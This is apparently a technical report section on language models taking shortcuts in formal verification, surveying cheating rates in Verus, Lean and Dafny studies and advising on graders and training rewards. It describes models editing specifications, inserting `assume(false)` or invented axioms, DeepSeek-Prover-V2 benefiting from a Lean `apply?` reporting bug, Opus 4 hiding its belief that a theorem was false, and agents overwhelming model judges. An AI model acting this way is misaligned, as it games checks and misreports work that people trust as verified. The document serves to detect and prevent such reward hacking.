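GPT-5's low cheating rate may come from giving up sooner, which leaves less occasion to cheat, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. It gave up after 3.7 minutes on average, while Sonnet 4 kept going for 9.2. The cheating that remained with the checker in place also tended to occur when a model could not find a proof. GPT-5 did not cheat less because it found more proofs, since it proved 50% of the tasks, compared with 64% for Sonnet 4 and 81% for Sonnet 4.5.

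Models that persist at a task do not always end up taking a shortcut. Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the study, spent more than $500 on one task, failed, and reported that the solver could not connect the facts.

Someone who uses verified code cares less about the share of tasks than about the share of accepted files that contain a shortcut. Suppose that without the checker each model would still have honestly proved as many tasks as it did with it, and that Verus accepted every file with a cheat. For Sonnet 4, the fake share of accepted files is then

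$$\frac{14}{64+14} \approx 18\%$$

The same calculation gives 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5. The real shares were probably higher, because the models proved fewer tasks when they had neither the checker nor a copy of Verus's standard library.

Yang and colleagues mention that their detector also sometimes rejected correct proofs, so a cheating rate taken directly from a tool may count some correct proofs as cheating.

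### Shortcuts among the failures

Other studies report shortcuts as a share of failures, which can make the same behaviour look far more common. Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven newer models on VerusBench, a set of 150 short functions, and on their own TLA+ tasks. Each model had three separate tries per function, with up to ten Verus runs per try. It returned the whole file, so it could edit the task.

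The researchers then took the functions that a model had failed to prove in all three tries and sorted those tries by how the last version of the file failed. In 5% of the 1,065 failed tries, Verus accepted the file but a separate check rejected it because the model had changed the code or the specification it was given.

GPT-5.6-terra took shortcuts in 27% of its 66 failed tries analysed, and Grok-4.5 in 24% of its 21. Both samples are small. For GPT-5.6-terra, that is about 18 of 450 total tries, or 4%. The true rate could be higher, because the analysis leaves out failed tries on functions that the model proved in another try.

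Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, the three strongest models on this benchmark, had no rejected edits, but they had only 21 failed tries between them. At the other end of the benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120b had rates of 1% and 2% on more than 300 failed tries each. These low rates are weak evidence of honesty, because most of the two models' files contained syntax errors, and Verus can accept a shortcut only if it is valid Verus code.

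This may explain an apparent conflict with *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, where Di and colleagues found smaller models especially prone to cheating but did not report a rate. They had trained their small models on Verus code, so those models could write files that Verus would accept.

On the TLA+ tasks, where a model returns only the body of one proof, edits to the task caused at most 1% of failures. Giving the model no control over the statement probably accounts for some of the difference, but the TLA+ tasks are also about 80 times as long and concern whole systems, and the weaker models seldom produced a valid proof.

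A rejected edit is not always an attempt to cheat, because a model may add a condition that the task appears to be missing. For the TLA+ tasks, Strelbytska and colleagues could rule out a missing condition because at least two models had proved each task as written.

In Vero, Ye and colleagues also report what share of a model's unproved specifications the grader rejected as cheating. For GPT-5.5 at very high effort, it was 14%. The model had proved about 86% of all specifications, so these rejections made up roughly 2% of the total. The cheating label is broad enough to include proofs of true claims. At least a quarter of the rejections came from the text-encoding repository `base58`, where the model had run compiled code to prove claims, including a true one about the 58-character alphabet.

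Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave no proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed. When Opus 4.8 had to write both code and proofs, it failed to prove 1,095 specifications. It did not attempt 1,074 of them, and the grader rejected its proofs of the other 21 for using forbidden axioms.

Lack of time explains the blanks better than honesty does. Half an hour into a 90-minute run, Opus 4.8 had typically written 195 lines of proof, and it wrote most of its text in the final 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 had written 833 lines after two minutes. It reached the hardest specifications with time to spare, so it had more opportunity to try something the grader would reject.

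### Which rates can be compared

The table lists the main figures, along with one from the early CryptoProver experiment described above and one from a small study of Rocq proofs, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026).

| Measurement | What counted as a shortcut | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 4 without the checker | Added assumptions, altered contracts or code | 14% | All tasks |
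| Yang and colleagues, any model with the checker | The same | Below 1.5% | All tasks |
| Strelbytska and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra on short functions | Edits to the task in a file that Verus accepted | 27% | Failed tries on functions never proved |
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at very high effort | Forbidden axioms and suspicious declarations | 14% | Unproved specifications |
| Ye and colleagues, Opus 4.8 writing code and proofs | Forbidden axioms | 1.9% | Unproved specifications |
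| Sun and colleagues, early CryptoProver run | Invented axioms | 0.9% | Gaps to fill |
| *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, six models | Forbidden constructs | 0% | 21 accepted proofs |

The two 14% rates are not comparable, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 cheats as often as Sonnet 4 did. One is a share of all tasks and the other is a share of failures, and running compiled code on a true claim counts only toward the second.

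The zero in the last row is weak evidence that shortcuts are rare. Six open-weight models made one attempt each at 100 theorems and produced 21 accepted proofs, none of which contained a forbidden construct. If 13% of accepted proofs contained one, a sample of 21 would still include none about one time in twenty. The figure also excludes rejected attempts, where most shortcuts would be.

The test conditions also differ. The agents in *VeruSAGE-Bench* could run the cheat checker and repair their files. In the VerusBench runs, each attempt ended as soon as Verus accepted the file, and the cheat check ran only afterwards, so the model could not undo an edit that the check flagged.

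Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Sonnet 4 cheated twice as often as Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with the same prompt, and the checker reduced the rate for both. Rates of weak specifications, such as the 9% that Bursuc and colleagues found in their benchmark, are a separate measure, because a specification can be weak even if no model tried to get around a proof.

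None of these rates includes shortcuts that nobody detected. The automatic check in the early CryptoProver run, for example, missed all eleven invented axioms.

### Why the accepted work is worse than the average attempt

A low rate of shortcuts per try can still produce a high share of fakes among the results that someone keeps. Suppose that in one try a model proves a task honestly with probability $p$, and with probability $q$ submits a shortcut that the checker misses. The chance of acceptance is $p+q$, so the fake share of accepted work is

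$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

When $q$ is 1%, the fake share is 2% if the model can prove the task half the time ($p$ = 50%), 9% if $p$ is 10%, 50% if $p$ is 1%, and 91% if $p$ is 0.1%. The model takes shortcuts equally often in all four cases, but the fake share rises because the model produces fewer honest proofs on harder tasks.

More tries do not change the fake share for a single task. The chance that the first accepted try is number $k$ and is fake is $(1-p-q)^{k-1}q$. The chance that the first accepted try is number $k$, fake or not, is $(1-p-q)^{k-1}(p+q)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $q/(p+q)$, which does not depend on $k$.

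Extra tries do change the share for a whole benchmark, because hard tasks contribute more of the accepted results as the number of tries grows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy tasks with $p$ at 50% and 100 hard ones with $p$ at 0.1%, again with $q$ at 1%. The model retries each task until the checker accepts something or the tries run out.

| Tries allowed per task | Tasks accepted | Of these, fake | Fake share |
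|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 110 | 11 | 10% |
| 100 | 167 | 63 | 38% |
| No limit | 200 | 93 | 46% |

Going from 10 tries to 100 adds 57 accepted tasks, but only about five of them are genuine, so the number of accepted tasks greatly overstates the improvement.

For simplicity, the calculation treats tries as independent and keeps $q$ the same for every task. Repeated tries on one task tend to fail in similar ways, so on some tasks the model may never find a shortcut that works. But Yang and colleagues observed that, with the checker in place, models tended to cheat when they had found no proof. That suggests $q$ is higher on hard tasks, which makes the problem worse.

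Heavy sampling is common in this field. Di and colleagues count a task as solved if any of up to 600 outputs passes. They justify this by noting that Verus never accepts a wrong proof, so one can keep sampling until a correct one appears. That holds only if some other check catches every shortcut. If a task is beyond the model and one try in a thousand gets a shortcut through, the chance of at least one fake success in 600 independent tries is

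$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%$$

They built their own cheat checker, so this does not show that their published results contain fakes. But a checker that is reliable enough for one attempt may still let a fake through over 600 attempts.

### How training spreads an accepted shortcut

A model trained on work that a checker accepted learns from the shortcuts as well as the proofs. On the hardest task above, 100,000 tries would produce about 100 genuine proofs and 1,000 shortcuts that the checker accepts. Whether developers fine-tune the model on those files or reward it for each acceptance, the shortcut gets ten times as much reinforcement as the proof, so the next version is likely to use it more often.

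A shortcut is also easier to reuse than a real proof. `assume(false)` works for both a sorting function and a file parser, but a proof about the first helps only a little with the second. A model that learns to use shortcuts on tasks it cannot solve may therefore also use them on tasks it could have solved without them.

Di and colleagues had good reason to worry about shortcuts because they trained in rounds. A first model generated programs with proofs, the ones that passed became training data for a second model, and the second model generated the next batch. Over the two rounds, the models wrote 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Verus verified 7.7 million of those, some after a round of debugging. If one in a thousand of the verified programs had contained an undetected shortcut, the data would have included 7,700 examples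 from which a model could learn to take shortcuts.

They report that training becomes very ineffective without a filter, but they do not publish a curve showing how quickly the cheating spreads. Developers knew of the risk earlier. AlphaVerus, a 2024 system that translated Dafny programs into Verus, combined a rule-based detector with a model that filtered the output, according to Strelbytska and colleagues.

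### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-known early case involved DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek announced at the end of April 2025. The company reported solutions to 49 problems from PutnamBench, many more than the previous best result. PutnamBench is a set of university competition problems in Lean. Lean users went through the proofs in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) opened.

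Within a day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. They relied on the Lean 4.9 bug that let a failed search leave a `sorry` without a warning. Eric Wieser said the command probably inserts `sorry` because people still working on a proof do not want an error about a goal they already know is open.

The missing warning also misled people who were looking for the problem. Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's solutions to another benchmark, miniF2F, and at first found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone then found an incomplete proof among them, and Poiroux realised that his check had relied on the same warning. A different tool, the Kimina Lean Server, correctly reported that one of the appendix proofs depended on `sorry`.

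Jason Rute called the miniF2F proof "likely an example of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean". Rute added that even `#print axioms` would have shown nothing suspicious, so an axiom audit alone might have missed it. Wieser suggested combining the audit with a replay of the compiled proof.

Rute first called the flaw a soundness bug, and Patrick Massot objected. Lean users reserve that term for a kernel that accepts a false proof, but this fault was in the software that reports on proofs. Rute dropped the term but still called the flaw a bug. The distinction affects what to repair, but a grader that relied on the missing warning would have accepted the proof either way.

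If DeepSeek's training used the same faulty check, a proof that ended in a failed `apply?` received the same reward as a complete one, and the model would have learned to write more proofs that end this way. This could happen without the model knowing about the flaw, and nothing in the discussion shows that it knew.

The participants also disagreed about whether Lean should change. Thomas Zhu wanted `apply?` to leave the goal open when the search fails, and thought this would help both people and models. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people to accommodate AI agents, and suggested an optional setting.

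### Claude Opus 4 and a theorem it judged false

A month later, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *System card*, a discussion among Lean users, Taucher (2025) pointed out a training transcript in which Opus 4 had to prove a difficult theorem in Lean. In its private reasoning, Opus 4 concluded that the theorem was false and that Lean would therefore reject any proof. Its final answer omitted this and presented a plausible-looking proof attempt.

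This shortcut could have misled only a person, because Lean would have rejected the attempt. The user would have lost some time looking for a mistake in a proof that could not be repaired. One participant in the discussion worried that a future model in the same position might know how to get Lean to accept an invalid proof.

The transcript is a single example, so it gives no rate. The system card reports that Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67% less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. Hard-coding means writing a program that simply outputs the results its tests expect. These figures are relative changes, so they don't show how often the models hard-code answers. A drop from 60% to 20% and a drop from 3% to 1% would both count as 67%. The figures also come from ordinary programming tasks, so they don't measure how often a model fakes a proof.

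A later model handled a similar situation much better. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file from the unfinished proof of an operating system, in which ten of the thirteen lemmas had no proof. After several failed attempts, the model flagged a lemma stating that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest never contains that element's value. This is false for `[1, 1]`, and the model proposed adding the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. It identified five lemmas in the file that needed correction, and human experts confirmed all five.

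A detector that treats every change to a specification as cheating would have flagged all five corrections. These edits can look exactly like a dishonest model's, since both add a condition that makes the lemma easier to prove. This case differs because the model pointed out the problem and experts could check it. The two episodes involve different models and tasks, so they do not show that newer models are more honest in general.

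### Whether models attack the kernel without being asked

By December 2026, Breitner had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

Breitner's remark comes from an account of kernel bugs, and the other evidence about the kernel agrees with it. The models in the studies above edited specifications, added assumptions, invented axioms or used compiled code. These are all ordinary features of the languages, and none requires a flaw in the checker. The closest case to an exception is the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which did depend on kernel bugs. Breitner followed that case as a Lean developer and evidently does not regard it as an unprompted attack.

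The evidence is less reassuring for the software around the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a flaw in how Lean reported unfinished proofs, and nobody is known to have asked it to exploit the flaw. Whether this contradicts Breitner depends on whether "try to exploit" requires a model to look for a weakness and use it deliberately. If it does, the DeepSeek case probably isn't a counterexample. But repeated selection can produce the same result without a deliberate search, and a grader has to reject the proof either way.

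Breitner's observation deserves some weight because he builds proof checkers and would hear about most serious incidents. But it is one person's experience, and it covers only attempts that somebody noticed. An invalid proof that every kernel accepted would look like an ordinary proof until someone had reason to doubt the theorem.

The observation also comes from a period when models had easier options. A model has little reason to look for a kernel bug if an edited contract or an invented axiom might pass. In 2026, models found several kernel bugs when people asked them to look. If graders block the easy shortcuts and training continues to reward acceptance, a model that stumbles on a kernel bug would be rewarded for using it, just as DeepSeek's model may have been for `apply?`. For now, the measured cases justify putting most of the effort into comparing statements and searching for assumptions.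 Kernel replay takes little enough compute for most software proofs that a grader can include it anyway.

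## Building graders and training rewards that do not pay for shortcuts

Most of the shortcuts researchers have caught are edited statements and unproved assumptions, which fast checks can find. A grader needs slower checks to find the rest. If developers train a model on the grader's verdicts, the model can learn to exploit any mistake the grader makes repeatedly.

### The order of the checks

A submission has to pass every check, so the order does not change which submissions the grader accepts. It does change the cost, and the reason the grader records for a rejection. Suppose check $A$ takes time $c_A$ and rejects a share $r_A$ of submissions, while check $B$ takes $c_B$ and independently rejects $r_B$. Running $A$ first takes $c_A + (1-r_A)c_B$ on average, because only the survivors go on to $B$. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that $A$ should go first if

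$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

For example, comparing the statement with the original might take a tenth of a second and reject 5% of submissions, which is one rejection for every two seconds of checking. Replaying the proof in a second kernel might take a minute and reject one submission in a thousand, or one for every 17 hours of checking.

Reliability is another reason for this order. A rule that compares two syntax trees gives the same answer every time, whereas a model judge reads text that the submitting model wrote and may be misled by it. The Lean Language Reference also orders its checks from weaker to stronger, with each check adding to the protections of the earlier ones.

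Here is how one submission fares. In the earlier sorting task, the model has to write `sort` and prove that its result is in order and contains the same elements as the input. Suppose the task's author defined `SameElements` to mean only that both lists contain the same values, and forgot about repeats. The model submits this code, with a valid proof:

```
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
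  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys =>
    if x < y then x :: y :: ys
    else if x = y then y :: ys
    else y :: place x ys

def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := l.foldr place []
```

The function `place` inserts a number into an ordered list unless the list already contains it, so `sort [2, 1, 1]` returns `[1, 2]`.

| Stage | What it adds for this submission |
|---|---|
| Paste the model's text into a clean copy of the task | The theorem and its definitions are the author's own |
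| Search for forbidden declarations | No new instance changes a symbol in the theorem, and the proof is about the code that runs |
| Build in a sandbox and list the axioms | The proof has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms |
| Run the function on known cases | The answers are right, but no test list contains a repeat |
| Replay the proof in other kernels | The result does not depend on tampering or on a bug in one kernel |
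| Ask a model judge to compare the code with the English task | The judge flags the branch that drops repeats |
| Have a person read the flagged part | The definition of `SameElements` is wrong |

All the mechanical stages correctly accept the submission, because the program meets its specification. The judge could easily have missed the problem. Since the fault is in the task, the task's author should fix the definition and regrade every submission, without recording any as cheating.

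The author could have found the error sooner by trying a substitute program that drops duplicates. When the statement is frozen, tests for weak specifications and contradictory hypotheses need to run only once, before any model sees the task. A model's own proof can still exploit a contradiction that those tests missed, so in Dafny and Verus the smoke test also has to run on each submission. If the model writes the specification, all of these tests have to run on each submission. In Dafny and Verus, a search for unproved assumptions replaces the axiom list, and a second solver is the closest substitute for replay.

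SafeVerify combines several stages in one script. It compares a compiled submission with a compiled reference file, replays the submission and allows only the three standard axioms. Axiom Math instead trusts the Lean environment so that its service can check many proofs quickly, and refers users with untrusted code to slower, isolated tools. In Rute and Hernández's discussion, Rute also advised against building a rigorous checker on `#print axioms`, because that command is interface code and may contain bugs.

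### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several tries at a task, the grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring tries more likely. A common method turns the score $r_i$ of each try into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task, each scored 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. If all eight fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing. If seven fail honestly and one gets a shortcut past the grader, the shortcut has an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. A rare shortcut can therefore supply the entire training signal on tasks that are too hard for the model.

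False alarms also harm training. If just one of the eight tries is a correct proof and the grader rejects it, the model loses its only success. If the grader also deducts points for cheating, the correct proof gets an advantage of about −2.6 and training reinforces the seven failures. A grader that forbids compiled code in proofs, as Vero's does, should therefore probably give a proof that uses it a zero and deduct points only for clear violations.

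*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a grader's mistakes as two rates, the share of correct solutions it rejects and the share of wrong ones it accepts. These rates describe random mistakes well, but a model can learn to repeat a shortcut. Suppose two graders each accept 1% of wrong proofs before training. One accepts them at random, and the other accepts every proof that uses a particular trick, which 1% of wrong proofs use. During training, the first grader's rate will stay near 1%, while the second's can climb towards 100% as the model learns the trick.

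*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this problem in an experiment. A model has to translate six digits into six pairs of symbols, but the verifier checks only the last pair, so a correct answer and a shortcut earn the same reward. During training, only separate audits that check whether the answer is correct can distinguish the two.

Developers can look for such flaws before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the verifier with faulty submissions, instead of training a model and diagnosing it afterwards. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, alters correct solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. For a proof grader, the harmful changes could include deleting `ensures` or importing `admit` under another name. The harmless ones could include renaming a lemma or adding a comment that mentions `assume(false)`. A grader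 that rejects the harmful changes but fails to accept the harmless ones may simply be too strict.

An all-or-nothing score also gives no credit for legitimate partial work. In Vero, a single module that does not build sets the whole repository's score to zero, which happened in seven of 344 runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 left three functions empty and scored 0 out of 127, although it proved 116 of the same specifications when given working code. That rule is defensible for a benchmark of finished software, but as a reward it would give this run the same score as an empty submission.

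Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit instead. They trained Qwen models to write proofs for Dafny and for Nagini, a verifier for Python. The score starts from the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the model has met. The grader counts these obligations before the run, so a model gains nothing by adding an invariant that is trivially true. A separate audit checks for altered specifications and unproved assumptions, and its result outranks the verifier's:

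| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| An assumption in place of a proof | −2 or lower |

On held-out Dafny tasks that required both code and proof, the largest model reached 93.5% with this reward and 71.0% with a reward of 1 or 0. When it had to write only the proof annotations, the figures were 76.7% and 75.2%. The two rewards differ in both partial credit and penalties, so the comparison cannot show how much the penalties contributed.

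### Penalising shortcuts or discarding them

Once a grader has caught a shortcut, developers can penalise the attempt or leave it out of the training update. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two methods for proofs. The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary programming problems. The model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Trained with no countermeasure, it overwrote the function without solving the problem in 79% of its answers.

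With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Either way, the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. Screening probably let a few shortcuts through because it removed only the answers that failed the real tests. Correct answers that overwrote the function stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce that behavior.

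With less accurate detectors, penalties still prevented shortcuts more reliably than screening, but they harmed the model's programming ability more. Across all detectors, shortcuts rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties. Each setting had only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

A penalty also has to be large enough. In this experiment, an honest wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and an accepted answer earned 3.5. The penalty took away 3, so a caught shortcut earned 0.5. With a detector that caught 90% of shortcuts, the average payoff for cheating was

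$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

Cheating therefore still scored better on average than an honest failure. Suppose the grader catches a share $d$ of shortcuts, and an accepted solution scores $R$ more than an honest failure. For cheating to score no better on average, a caught shortcut must score at least $R(1-d)/d$ below an honest failure. Here that gap is a third of a point, so a penalty of about 3.4 would have been enough.

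By the same reasoning, the penalties that Ma and colleagues chose deter inserted assumptions more strongly than altered specifications. If an honest half-finished proof scores 0.5, inserting an assumption has a lower expected reward than that proof once the audit catches more than half of such attempts. For altering the specification, the audit must catch more than 83%. It may well do so, because it requires an exact match with the original specification.

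However, a model can submit several times per run, and the score depends on the best submission. A model that tries a shortcut, gets caught and then submits its half-finished proof still earns 0.5. Trying the shortcut therefore can't lower the model's score, and could raise it to 3 if the audit misses it. To prevent this, a grader could count a caught shortcut against the whole run.

Penalties work better for violations that a precise rule can establish, because false alarms are then rare. Screening is the only option when developers fine-tune on accepted proofs, as in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, because that training uses no negative scores.

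### The argument about training against one checker

*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), posted on the Lean community's chat in May 2025, soon after Lean users had found the missing warning that benefited DeepSeek-Prover-V2, argued that better checkers might not be enough. Developers reward proof-writing models for proofs that a checker accepts. With enough exploration, a model will find any flaw that helps its proofs pass, and training will then reinforce its use of that flaw. The developers would see only a rising score, which would not alert them to the problem.

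One proposed remedy was to plant statements known to be false, called canaries, among the training tasks. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a flaw. Another proposed remedy was to train a second model to judge proofs without access to Lean, and to reward it for reporting its true confidence.

Jason Rute questioned whether such flaws are inevitable, since graders that rely on a small, heavily inspected core, several checkers and eventually a verified kernel leave little to attack. He proposed using a fast checker during training, periodically running more rigorous checks to find its bugs, and requiring the rigorous checks for any published result. GasStationManager agreed that this was necessary but pointed out that some users also need to trust compiled code, which enlarges the trusted base.

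Events since then support both sides. Lean users now have independent kernels, a verified kernel and a tool that compares statements, much as Rute wanted. But in July 2026 a false proof got past two kernels, the kind of flaw that canaries are meant to reveal. Even with excellent final checks, the fast checker determines what the model learns, so it is essential to compare the two periodically.

Rute also doubted that models would attempt a blatantly false canary, and thought a less obvious one might work better. For verified software, a good canary is a program with a subtle known bug, paired with a specification that the bug violates. Models do seem to take the bait in ordinary programming, since *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which coding agents with impossible tasks often exploited the tests. Suppose one try in a thousand gets a shortcut past the grader. A hundred canaries with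 eight tries each would then reveal it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 55\%$$

Developers should keep canaries out of training updates. GasStationManager worried that discarding every model that falls for a canary might leave only models that have learned to avoid canaries.

### Separating the roles

In TLA-Verus, by Strelbytska and colleagues, the model that writes a proof works on its own copy and can send changes to a development branch. Only a separate set of scripts can merge the proof, so the model cannot edit the task, approve its own work or change the record.

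The scripts never merge a version that a reviewer has rejected. Without this rule, the model could keep requesting reviews until a reviewer accepted the version. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a bad proof 10% of the time, the proof has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent reviews. The model can still make a trivial edit and submit the result as a new version, so a grader should also limit the number of reviews.

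The scripts record every check, review and merge in a log and sign each entry with a key that the proving model cannot read. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. The model can read the log but not change it. When Strelbytska and colleagues test models on their benchmark, they also remove the reference proofs from the data and deny the test jobs access to the originals.

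These barriers don't make the reviewer's judgement independent. If the same model plays both roles, it may make the same mistake twice.

### Honest exits

An honest exit lets a model report that a specification is wrong instead of failing or cheating, but the model can also use it to avoid a hard proof.

Suppose a model earns a reward $e$ for reporting that a task is faulty without proving it, while an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$. Reporting a fault has the higher expected reward whenever $e > p$. On a task the model can solve once in a hundred tries, even a reward of 0.02 for an unproved report favors reporting a fault over attempting the task. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an experiment with two deduction tasks in which training collapsed on one task and the model always answered "Unknown".

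The safest way for a model to respond to a faulty task is to prove formally that the task is faulty. Such a proof can receive the full reward because the grader can check it like any other proof. Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 specification defects while preparing Vero, 34 of them based on a valid proof that a model had submitted. These proofs also need the full set of checks, because a model can fake a refutation by inventing an axiom.

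A model may be unable to produce a formal refutation even when the task is faulty. It should then be able to describe the problem in words for no reward and no penalty, so that a person or another model can investigate. The scoring by Ma and colleagues does not include this option. A model that submits nothing gets −1.5, which is worse than the score for altering the specification, although an honest partial proof scores higher than either.

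In TLA-Verus, the reviewing model retraces every claim that a property is false, as it did for the leader-election protocol. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system still cannot reliably tell a false statement from a true one that is too hard to prove. A count of "unprovable" tasks from such a system therefore includes an unknown number that are only hard to prove.

### What model judges add

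Rules can find a forbidden keyword, but they cannot determine whether a specification matches an English request or whether an unusual declaration is justified. Vero consults a judge only about declarations that a rule has flagged, which limits both the cost of judging and the number of honest submissions that a mistaken judge can harm.

GasStationManager tried two models from 2025, o3 and Claude Opus 4, on the DeepSeek proof with the failed `apply?`. Neither had access to Lean, but both correctly rejected the proof and pointed to that line. However, Thomas Zhu noticed that o3 had also invented several errors and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Both models then rejected a valid proof because they could not follow its dense chain of tactics. They did better when they only had to check whether each intermediate claim was true. This was an informal test of old models, so it gives no error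 rate, but it shows why a model's judgment should not override the kernel's check of whether a proof is valid.

The Qwen3-4B experiment measured the accuracy of a judge, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge classified 67% of answers correctly before training but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the shortcuts, so many of its mistakes were false alarms. Penalizing the answers it flagged gave some protection, but the trained model learned less programming. When the judge's verdicts were used to screen answers instead, two of three runs ended with widespread shortcuts.

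The judges in *Beyond Compilation* did much better, but on honest translations. A model in training may instead learn what the judge overlooks.

*Gaia2* describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false acceptances. Adding a style check stopped this. In one Qwen3-4B run, the answers grew unusually long and the judge missed shortcuts. A grader can reduce this risk by limiting the length of submissions and removing comments before the judge reads them. When a person confirms a judge's finding, the grader's author should turn it into a rule if possible.

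### What to publish with a result

Readers can assess a result only if they know what the grader checked. The configuration file for Lean's comparator, documented on Reservoir, is a useful starting point for reporting this. It specifies the trusted file, the submitted file, the theorems to compare, the permitted axioms and whether to use a second kernel. The table extends this list to a full report, with invented entries for a repaired version of the sorting task.

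| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool versions | Lean 4.36.0, with the exact version of each checker |
| Frozen statement | The file with `sort_correct` and its definitions, its hash, and who compared it with the English task |
| Remaining assumptions | Lean's compiler, with no limit on running time in the specification |
| Axiom list | `propext`, `Quot.sound` |
| Kernels | Official kernel and nanoda, both accepted |
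| Tries | 400, stopping at the first accepted proof |
| Rejected submissions | 9 for compiled code, 2 for new instances, 388 with no complete proof |

The entry should name the verifier's version, because different releases can give different verdicts on the same file. Strelbytska and colleagues pinned their benchmark to one version of Verus because every task fails to compile under a later release, whatever the proof. For Dafny and Verus, the entry should also name the solver and its time limit.

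The report should give the number of tries, because the share of fakes among accepted results can rise as a model retries hard tasks. It should also group rejected submissions by reason, with examples. Readers can tell that many rejections in Vero came from running compiled code only because Ye and colleagues used separate categories.
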